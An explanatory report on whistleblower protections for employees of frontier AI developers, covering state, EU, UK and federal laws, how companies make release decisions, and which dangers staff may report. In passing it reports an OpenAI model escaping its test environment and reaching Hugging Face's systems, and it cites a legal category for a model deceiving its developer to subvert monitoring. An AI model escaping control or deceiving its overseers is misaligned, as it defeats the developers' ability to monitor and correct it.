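# Whistleblower protections in AI companies and their effect on decisions to release models

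## What whistleblower protection is and which laws apply to AI companies

Whistleblower protection is the part of employment law that forbids employers from punishing workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. A whistleblower is a person who reports something they learned about through their work, either to a manager inside the organisation or to someone outside it, such as a regulator. The law protects only some reports, called protected disclosures, and each statute sets its own limits on what a report can be about, which jobs are covered and who can receive the report. Lawyers call the forbidden punishment retaliation, which includes dismissal, demotion, lost pay and any other harm that an employer inflicts because someone made a report.

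Whistleblower protections matter a good deal in the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, because a private employer there can ordinarily fire a worker for any reason or none, and whistleblower laws are an exception to that rule. Since 2025, California and Illinois have created exceptions for companies that build the most advanced AI models, and members of Congress have proposed others. The practical value of these protections depends largely on whether a report can affect a release decision, which is a company's choice about whether to make a model available, when, to whom and with which safeguards.

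### Which companies the new state laws cover

The state laws apply only to frontier developers, so they don't cover most firms that sell AI products. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. California's law, SB 53, uses the same two tiers.

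The larger companies must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk from their models. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain listed kinds. In Illinois, the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.

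Because these laws require a company to follow its framework, an employee who reports that it skipped a safety test promised there is reporting a violation of law. Before these laws, a company that skipped a promised test had usually broken no law.

### What insiders see before anyone else

Employees test unreleased models, read the results and hear about incidents, while outsiders depend on what the company chooses or is obliged to tell them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, found that information is scarce on how companies acquire data, their safety and security practices, their testing before release, and the effects of their models after release. It recommended whistleblower protections as one remedy, alongside outside evaluation and public information-sharing, because employees can supply facts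 that developers don't disclose. The report took no position on any particular bill, and Newsom signed SB 53 three months later.

The new disclosure duties only partly close this gap. The Illinois statute, for example, requires a large frontier developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments before or when it deploys a new model. Because the developer can publish on the day of release, the public may first learn of a worrying result when the model is already available. The developer also writes the summary itself and may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

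Incident reporting also has gaps. The Illinois General Assembly gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, but it defined such incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained system) and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts, even if only property is damaged. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Many near misses will fall outside these categories, so an employee may be a regulator's only source on a near miss in the weeks before a release. The reports that the state does receive are exempt from disclosure under its freedom of information law.

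### The gap in American law

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private employees. Congress has legislated sector by sector, often after a disaster. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger even when no law has been broken, but it protects only government employees (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Federal law protects private employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and a warning about AI safety usually fits none of them.

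Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, for example, protects employees only if they reasonably believe that the information they report shows a breach of a statute, rule or regulation. Sayidali and colleagues name one exception, New York.

An employee may believe that a model is dangerous but be unable to name a law that the company is breaking. Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised this problem in a 2024 open letter. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate it with an incident from July 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They conclude that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told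 a government body. An employee with a mortgage and unvested shares may well assume that it would not, so the gap in the law does harm before any lawsuit, when employees decide whether to speak.

### The laws and their status

Five regimes now matter most for staff at the leading companies. Only California and Illinois wrote detailed whistleblowing clauses specifically for AI developers.

| Law | Date | Status in December 2026 | Whistleblowing clauses of its own |
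|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Signature on 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signature in December 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, a general statute already in force, applies |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signature on 6 July 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, in Section 20 |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 87 | Adoption in June 2024 | Article 87 applies since 2 August 2026 | One article, which extends the general Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) to breaches of the AI Act |
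| United Kingdom, Public Interest Disclosure Act | 1998 | In force since July 1999 | The whole Act concerns whistleblowing, but no clause is specific to AI |

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision of its own, but this matters less because section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects private employees who report dangerous activity by their employer. Since January 2022, it has covered employees who reasonably believe that the activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not it breaks a law. A safety researcher in Manhattan could therefore rely on section 740 before the legislature took up frontier AI. The RAISE Act adds new duties for developers, and employees will be able to report breaches of those duties under section 740 as well.

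Illinois was the third state to pass a comprehensive frontier AI law, after California and New York. It was the first to require independent safety audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide to the Act by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The whistleblower clauses take effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and commission an audit don't begin until 1 January 2028. During 2027, an Illinois employee can therefore report a catastrophic danger or a breach of duties already in force, such as incident reporting, but not a breach of the framework duty.

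The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages. Duties on providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Article 87, which links the Act to the Whistleblower Directive, did not apply until a year later. During that year, the Directive protected an employee who reported a breach of those duties only if the breach also fell under a subject it already covered, such as product safety or data protection. Article 87 now applies, though it covers only infringements of the Act and does not extend to dangers that break no rule.

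The British statute is the oldest of the five and one of the broader ones in this respect. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a danger to someone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken.

### The federal proposals

Three federal proposals would protect AI whistleblowers across the United States. None had become law by early December 2026.

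The oldest of the three bills is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House companion, H.R. 3460, on the same day. The law firm Steptoe still listed both as "Introduced" in its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 16 June. Sayidali and colleagues consider this bill the strongest, chiefly because it would protect warnings of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security even where no law forbids the conduct.

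After their bill stalled, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The amendment extended the protection to contractors as well as employees. Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass every year, so sponsors of stalled measures often try to attach them to it. Sayidali and colleagues judged this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The Washington Sun reported in "Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls" (December 2026) that lawmakers were still arguing over the bill's contents on 3 December. The amendment will become law this way only if the final bill includes it.

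The third proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It ranges from workforce training to data centres. The contents list in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) includes Section 113 on "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers" and Section 121 on the "federalization" of state laws on model development. The proposal was still a draft in August.

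By then, its sponsors had moved part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a national framework of risk management, audits and incident reporting. The announcement does not mention whistleblowers, and neither does the summary of the bill in PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. Obernolte also sponsors the House whistleblower bill, so the sponsors may have left protections to that bill rather than dropped their support for them. According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But if it passed alone, the employees best placed to alert the Secretary would gain no new federal protection for doing so.

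The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly as well. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, spent August pressing for a September committee session to amend and vote on it (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

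### Would a federal law cancel the state clauses?

Federal law can override state law on the same subject, a power called preemption. The draft Great American AI Act would use this power to bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The law firm DLA Piper warns in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this language could apply to the frontier laws of all three states.

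It is less clear whether the bar would cover their whistleblower clauses. A rule against dismissing an employee arguably regulates employment rather than model development. But the California and Illinois clauses apply only to frontier developers, which the statutes define by their training of a model, and Section 113 of the draft offers a federal replacement. The best evidence of the sponsors' intent is Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), in which Trahan's office said that the three state laws would be "federalized", with whistleblower standards set at the federal level. On that reading, Section 113 would replace the state clauses for three years. General statutes such as New York's section 740 would probably survive because they apply to every employer, not just AI developers.

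The FRONTIER Act would override less state law. According to PolicyRisk's summary, it would bar new state obligations on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits, and incident reporting. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, welcomed the "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. A state ban on retaliation would probably stand because it falls outside these areas. A developer might still challenge other parts of a state's whistleblower section, for instance by arguing that a compulsory internal reporting channel is a form of incident reporting.

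A federal law that displaced Illinois's rules on frameworks, audits and incidents would also indirectly weaken the state's whistleblower protections, even if Congress left the whistleblower section untouched. That section protects reports of a catastrophic danger and reports that the developer has violated the Act. The developer could no longer violate the displaced rules, so the protection for reporting violations would lose most of its coverage. An employee who discovered that the company had ignored its own framework would then have to show a catastrophic danger or find protection in another statute.

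Section 17 of the Illinois Act lets a developer comply with a designated federal regime instead, provided that regime has equivalent rules on incident reporting, risk reduction and audits. The regime does not have to protect whistleblowers to qualify. However, federal rules can replace only the Illinois requirements they cover, so a developer that switched to a federal regime without a whistleblower clause should still be bound by the ban on retaliation in Section 20.

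## How commercial pressure enters a release decision and what a report can change

Neither California nor Illinois requires a developer to ask permission before releasing a model. The decision stays inside the company, where executives weigh the risk of release against the drawbacks of waiting. Whether an employee's report can change the outcome depends on who makes the decision, what they already know and what they stand to lose.

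### From test results to sign-off

At OpenAI, a release decision starts with tests for three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every new frontier model and collect the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, compares the results with two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for instance by helping an expert develop a new and highly lethal pathogen. If the results are unclear, the group can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or tests by outside specialists.

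The next step is to choose safeguards. A model rated High needs them before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that it works and the remaining risk. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions.

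The group only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without their participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from the leadership, and the board can reverse a decision.

OpenAI is revising this procedure. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company considers its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate stages for research, internal use and outside release, with a review before a model moves from one to the next. An employee who objects at the first review does so before the company has promised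 customers anything.

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force from October 2024 to February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision on releasing a model. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adds public Risk Reports, in which the company explains why it believes the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. Anthropic (2026) has also committed to briefing its Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly. The Trust helps choose the company's directors, so these briefings could matter, but they do not give it a veto over releases.

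Google DeepMind assigns the release decision to committees. The February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, requires a safety case for a model that reaches a "critical capability level". A safety case is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company releases the model only after a corporate governance body finds the argument adequate. That edition lists several bodies that could fill this role, including the AGI Safety Council, but names no individual with final authority.

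A company's best-known safety framework may not be the one with legal force. OpenAI's framework under California law is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a shorter document than its Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection, and to document why it considers the risk acceptable. Anthropic also addresses California's requirements in a separate compliance document. An employee who sees a colleague skip a step in the Preparedness Framework should therefore check whether the legal document contains the same promise. If it doesn't, the colleague may have broken company policy without breaking the law.

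### Where the pressure acts

A launch date limits the time for testing. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush through a new testing procedure, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a single week had been enough time to finish the tests, but that it was not the best way to do them.

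OpenAI denied cutting corners. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it reports that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of the model for several months before deployment. Both accounts can be true because the outside testers worked on successive unfinished versions, while the dispute concerned the company's own tests for catastrophic abilities. Those tests are most informative on a version close to the one customers will use.

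In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported a more serious allegation, that an analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. OpenAI's own assessment, published three months after the model, rated the persuasion risk "medium", and the framework then permitted release at that level. If the Journal's sources were right, a longer test period could have caught the problem before release. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm.

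Testing seems to have become faster still. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI says this is because it now releases models more often and needs automated tests that can keep up. Faster tests leave employees less time to notice a problem and persuade anyone to look at it, though the tests themselves are not necessarily worse.

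Pressure can also affect how people read the results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. When a threshold is vague, a manager who wants to keep a launch date can argue for the reading that allows it. OpenAI says in its legal framework that it has treated models as over a threshold when staff could not rule that out, which is one defence against this. Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

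Safeguards require money as well as time. eWeek reported OpenAI's estimate that continuously monitoring its models adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work requires. Filters that block dangerous requests also block some legitimate ones, which annoys paying customers. The Preparedness Framework commits the advisory group to recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible, but it also gives a product team grounds to resist an expensive safeguard.

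The executive who approves a release also answers for revenue and fundraising. An unreleased model earns nothing, and customers may sign contracts with a rival while they wait. Investors judge an AI company partly by its latest model. OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model in September 2024, about three weeks before it announced a $6.6 billion funding round at a valuation of $157 billion. Executives in that position know that a delay could cost the company revenue and investment, though the timing does not prove that the funding talks influenced the release.

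Banks and other high-risk businesses often give a senior risk officer or internal auditors the job of resisting commercial pressure. Few AI companies had committed to either when Stelling and colleagues scored them. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and the highest was Anthropic's 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit.

### Clauses that let a company respond to its rivals

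Some companies have written competition into their safety rules. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, which is easy if the rival has almost none. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. However, the clause is not in the framework that has legal force in California, so OpenAI would still have to find the remaining risk acceptable under that framework.

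Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the industry recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained to Time magazine, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

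The two companies have thus reached similar positions. OpenAI starts with a full set of safeguards and allows itself to reduce them, while Anthropic starts with a smaller unconditional set and adds to it when rivals do their part. Google DeepMind took a looser position in the February 2025 edition of its framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

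In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that Anthropic's new policy contains no gate that a model must pass before release. That is a fair criticism of the text, though Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The company has also held models back when no rule forced it to. In late November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists the company's steps that month as voluntary actions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Because a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, an employee who thought the pause had ended too soon would have no broken promise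 to report, unless the company had written the pause into its legal framework.

There is a reasonable argument for competitor clauses. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a company that delays its own prevents less harm and loses customers to the rival. But Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure their risk against each other could weaken their standards together. Whether a company is justified in using such a clause depends largely on facts that outsiders can't check, such as how capable the rival's model is and how weak its safeguards are. An employee may know that the company never made the comparison, or made it and got an inconvenient answer. OpenAI's conditions are specific enough that such an employee could say which one the company had failed to meet.

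### Choices between full release and none

Executives can give different customers different levels of access to a model. Anthropic released a single model in two versions in November 2026, as "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" explains. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access. The company can sell the riskier abilities to customers it has vetted while blocking them for everyone else.

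A developer can also change the model itself. The Next Web reported in "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (October 2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot had a particular reason to act during training, because it planned to publish the model's weights. Once other people have the weights, the developer can't restrict access or withdraw the model.

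Even OpenAI's most serious rating leads to conditions on release more often than to a refusal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that it would release the model with stronger safeguards. This was consistent with its Preparedness Framework, which calls for a halt to development at that level only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides what is adequate.

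These options make an employee's task easier because executives who would not cancel a launch may still agree to restrict one feature, delay access for unvetted customers or test a single ability for another month. A report that leads to any of these has changed the release decision, even if the model comes out on schedule.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, delaying a release-ready model by two months to improve its safeguards would cost the company $300 million and remove a 1% chance that the model causes $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, so the delay is worth $200 million more to society than it costs.

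The company would bear only a fifth of any harm, because many victims could not prove what caused their losses and others would never sue. Its expected loss is therefore $100 million, less than the $300 million cost of waiting. So it releases the model, which leaves it $200 million better off than waiting would, but leaves society as a whole $200 million worse off.

In general, the company delays only if

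*s* × *p* × *H* + *R* > *D*

where *s* is the share of the harm that the company bears, *p* is the probability that the delay would remove, *H* is the size of the harm, *D* is the cost of delay and *R* is any further expected cost of releasing now. Here *s* × *p* × *H* is $100 million and *D* is $300 million, so a report must add more than $200 million in expected cost to reverse the choice.

Fines alone will not do that. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the developer's own framework. The company would need to expect more than 200 maximum fines for the total to exceed the $200 million, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

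The example leaves out factors that could change the answer. Rivals would gain part of the $300 million the company loses, so the delay would cost society less than that, but users would also go without a useful model for two months. A rival's behaviour could matter more. If a rival were about to release an equally dangerous model, the delay might remove only 0.2 percentage points of risk. The expected benefit would then be $100 million, and on these numbers society would do better if the company released its model.

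### Four ways a report can change the decision

A report can inform the people who decide whether to release a model. In the example, executives who already believe the risk is 1% will release, so a report that confirms the figure won't change their decision. The company bears a fifth of the harm, so it delays only if the probability exceeds 3%. An employee who shows that the tests missed a serious weakness might raise the estimate above that threshold.

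A report can also change a decision by revealing a cheaper option. Suppose that restricting access to one feature would cost $60 million and remove four-fifths of the risk. The company would avoid $80 million in expected losses, so it would gain from the restriction even without a legal threat. Society would avoid $400 million in expected harm at a cost of $60 million, a better result than the full delay. This is probably the easiest way for a report to succeed, because the employee is asking executives to do something that already serves the company's interests.

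A report can raise the company's expected liability. A dated warning makes it harder for executives to argue later that they could not have foreseen the harm, and courts may award higher damages against a company that knew. To reverse the decision in the example, the warning would have to raise the company's share of the harm from a fifth to more than three-fifths, or over $30 billion if the disaster happened. A company that could not pay that much would have less reason to fear the liability. The threat also depends on whether victims or prosecutors can obtain a surviving record of the warning.

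A report can bring in a government, which may be able to act before anyone suffers harm. If a forced withdrawal after launch would cost the company $500 million, a report would have to raise the chance of withdrawal by more than 40 percentage points to change the decision. Whether a report could realistically do that depends on the powers of the agency that receives it, which vary widely.

Finally, the prospect of a report can deter a bad decision. Executives who expect a skipped test to reach the board or a regulator may decide to run the test. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. That evidence concerns audits and ordinary staff, so it supports the idea only indirectly. Deterrence also depends on liability and government action. If executives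 put the chance of a report at one in four, they must expect a report to cost the company more than $800 million for the expected loss to exceed the $200 million gain from releasing. Some executives may respond by letting fewer people see the test results.

A sceptic can object that executives often already know the risk and have accepted it. At OpenAI, accepting the remaining risk is part of the chief executive's job, and the advisory group's reports are supposed to set out exactly what that risk is. The objection most weakens the claim that a whistleblower's report works by informing executives. It weakens the case for liability much less, because liability can increase when executives knew of a danger and went ahead. Government action and deterrence also remain possible, since neither requires executives to learn anything new about the model.

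The information in a report still has some value under commercial pressure, because executives and directors do not see everything. Homewood and colleagues note that senior managers and boards may not know whether their own staff are following the safety framework, and that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not told management. A chief executive may see a model's test score in a summary without learning that the testers ran out of time. OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision, but it is unlikely to do so because of a flaw it does not know about.

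## Which dangers an employee may report

An employee who reports a serious flaw in a model may have legal protection either because the company has broken a law or because the model is dangerous. The second ground matters because a company can be about to release a harmful model without having broken any rule. California and Illinois protect some staff of frontier developers on both grounds, but they define danger far more narrowly than general whistleblower laws such as New York's.

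### Violations of the AI laws

SB 53 turns several formerly voluntary practices into legal duties, and an employee can report a breach of any of them as a violation of law. The law does not prohibit companies from releasing dangerous models.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading claims about the catastrophic risks of their frontier models or how they manage those risks. Large frontier developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. A whistleblower therefore has a much stronger case with evidence of what managers knew, such as an email showing that they had test results contradicting the claim before they published it.

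The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the law gives employees legal protection for the first time when they correct a company's statements about its safety framework. This may slightly overstate the change, because employees could already report breaches of California's ban on deceptive advertising. But they would have had to argue that a technical safety document was advertising.

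Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An employee who reasonably believes that the company has failed to report an incident can report that failure, and would almost certainly have to describe the incident to do so.

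For this purpose, California defines a critical safety incident almost exactly as Illinois does, so theft of weights or loss of control of a model generally counts only if it causes death or injury. California's employment provisions use a slightly wider definition, under which theft of weights also counts if it causes only property loss. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not extend the company's duty to report.

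For release decisions, the most useful duty is probably the one that requires a large developer to follow its own framework, because an employee can report a skipped test without showing that the model is dangerous. However, the company writes the framework and can change it. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so it could apparently relax a rule and release a model under the new version before disclosing or explaining the change.

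The Illinois General Assembly also barred large developers from tying their auditors' pay to the findings, which SB 53 does not do. Once the audits begin in 2028, an employee could therefore report managers who offered an auditor a bonus for a favourable audit.

None of these duties requires a company to announce every danger it finds. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, point out that a developer need not update its published risk assessment when staff discover a new risk. SB 53 also does not require the company to act on that risk before harm occurs. A company may promise more in its framework, and repeating an outdated assessment could become misleading. In other cases, an employee who wants to warn the state must rely on the danger ground.

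### What counts as a catastrophic risk

California and Illinois protect warnings of a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The danger must meet every part of the definition of catastrophic risk.

The first part is a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries would meet it, but exactly 50 deaths would not.

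An employee does not have to multiply the harm by its probability. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 20,000 deaths has an expected toll of 20, but the possible harm is well over the threshold. It is less clear whether a chance that small is "material", as the definition requires, because neither statute explains the word.

The $1 billion alternative may help whistleblowers less than it appears to. If a model acting alone could steal $2 billion from banks, that would be a catastrophic risk. But the employee must also reasonably believe that there is a danger to public health or safety, and a company could argue that a purely financial loss endangers neither. An attack that damaged a power grid would meet this requirement more easily, because people depend on electricity for heating and medical care.

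All the harm must come from a single incident. If criminals used a model in 100 separate incidents that each killed 10 people, 1,000 people would die without any incident reaching the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a significant limit, because one model can harm many people in different ways and at different times.

The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

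The condition about oversight excludes an attack that a human directs, however much damage it does. AI agents can make it hard to tell whether a human directed an attack. A user might choose a target, give the model one instruction and leave it to work alone for a day. An employee could argue that nobody meaningfully supervised the attack, and the company could reply that the user had planned it.

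Both states also exclude risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form elsewhere. A company might therefore defend a model that helps with weapons by showing that each fact in its answers appears in a textbook. The employee could respond that the model selected the facts, put them in order and corrected the user's mistakes, which no textbook does. The company can't rely on a rival's model giving the same answers, because the other source can't be a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data).

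The exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government could matter as the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI. Luskin (2025) objects in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that lawful government activity can still kill people, and cites the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. An employee who thought a lawful military use of a model endangered civilians could not rely on the danger ground in either state. The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes together with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

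California's employment provisions cover dangers from any foundation model that a frontier developer builds, while Illinois covers only dangers from models above the 10^26 computing threshold. An employee in San Francisco could therefore report a catastrophic danger from a frontier developer's model below the threshold with legal protection, but a colleague in Chicago might not be protected for making the same report.

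The definition is hard to meet. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap in the law with the OpenAI model that escaped a test and reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Escaping a developer's control is one of the listed kinds of behaviour, but an employee who had foreseen the escape would also have needed reason to think that one such incident could harm more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property.

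The danger ground also leaves out some incidents that companies must report. If a model escapes control and injures one person, the developer must tell the state. An employee who warns of that injury beforehand has no protection on the danger ground, because one injury is far below the threshold. The law thus gives employees better protection for reporting that a company failed to disclose an accident than for giving a warning that might have prevented it.

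### How courts read "substantial and specific danger"

The phrase in the California and Illinois laws is nearly identical to one in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, so judges may well look to federal decisions on that Act. Those decisions don't bind state courts interpreting state law.

The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, which patrols parks, monuments and some major roads around Washington. In late 2003, she told a Washington Post reporter and a congressional aide that the force had too few officers to protect the public. The Interior Department dismissed her in July 2004. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, first treated her statements as a policy disagreement, which the law did not protect.

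The Federal Circuit rejected that approach in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), because someone who disagrees with a policy may also reveal a danger that it creates. This reasoning would help an employee of an AI company whose executives had considered a risk and decided to accept it. Calling the release a business judgement would not by itself remove protection from a report about the danger.

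The court told the Board to consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Likelihood and timing help determine whether a danger is specific, and seriousness helps determine whether it is substantial. The judges also quoted an example from a 1978 Senate report, in which an engineer's warning about an inadequate cooling system in a nuclear reactor would be protected, but a general complaint that the Environmental Protection Agency does too little for the environment would not.

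In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied these factors to Chambers's newspaper interview. It protected her statement that accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, because the statement identified a cause and a harm that had already occurred. It did not protect her remark that she had asked for $8 million more, because a budget figure alone reveals no danger.

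In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the Merit Systems Protection Board then ruled on her other statements. The Board protected her report that drug dealers were returning to smaller parks, and her report that officers on another parkway had ignored drunk drivers because an arrest would take both officers off patrol. It did not protect her fear that a visitor or employee might die, or her prediction that the staffing crisis would "almost surely result in the loss of life". Those statements gave a reader no way to judge whether she was right. The Board ordered the department to cancel her dismissal more than six years after it took effect.

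An employee at an AI company who writes only that a model "will get people killed" would be making the kind of statement on which Chambers lost. It would be safer to report that a safety filter failed in 9 of 60 trials, that managers have known since Monday and that the launch is on Friday. A general warning can also be protected if more specific statements support it, as the Board found with Chambers's broad remark about "declining safety in parks".

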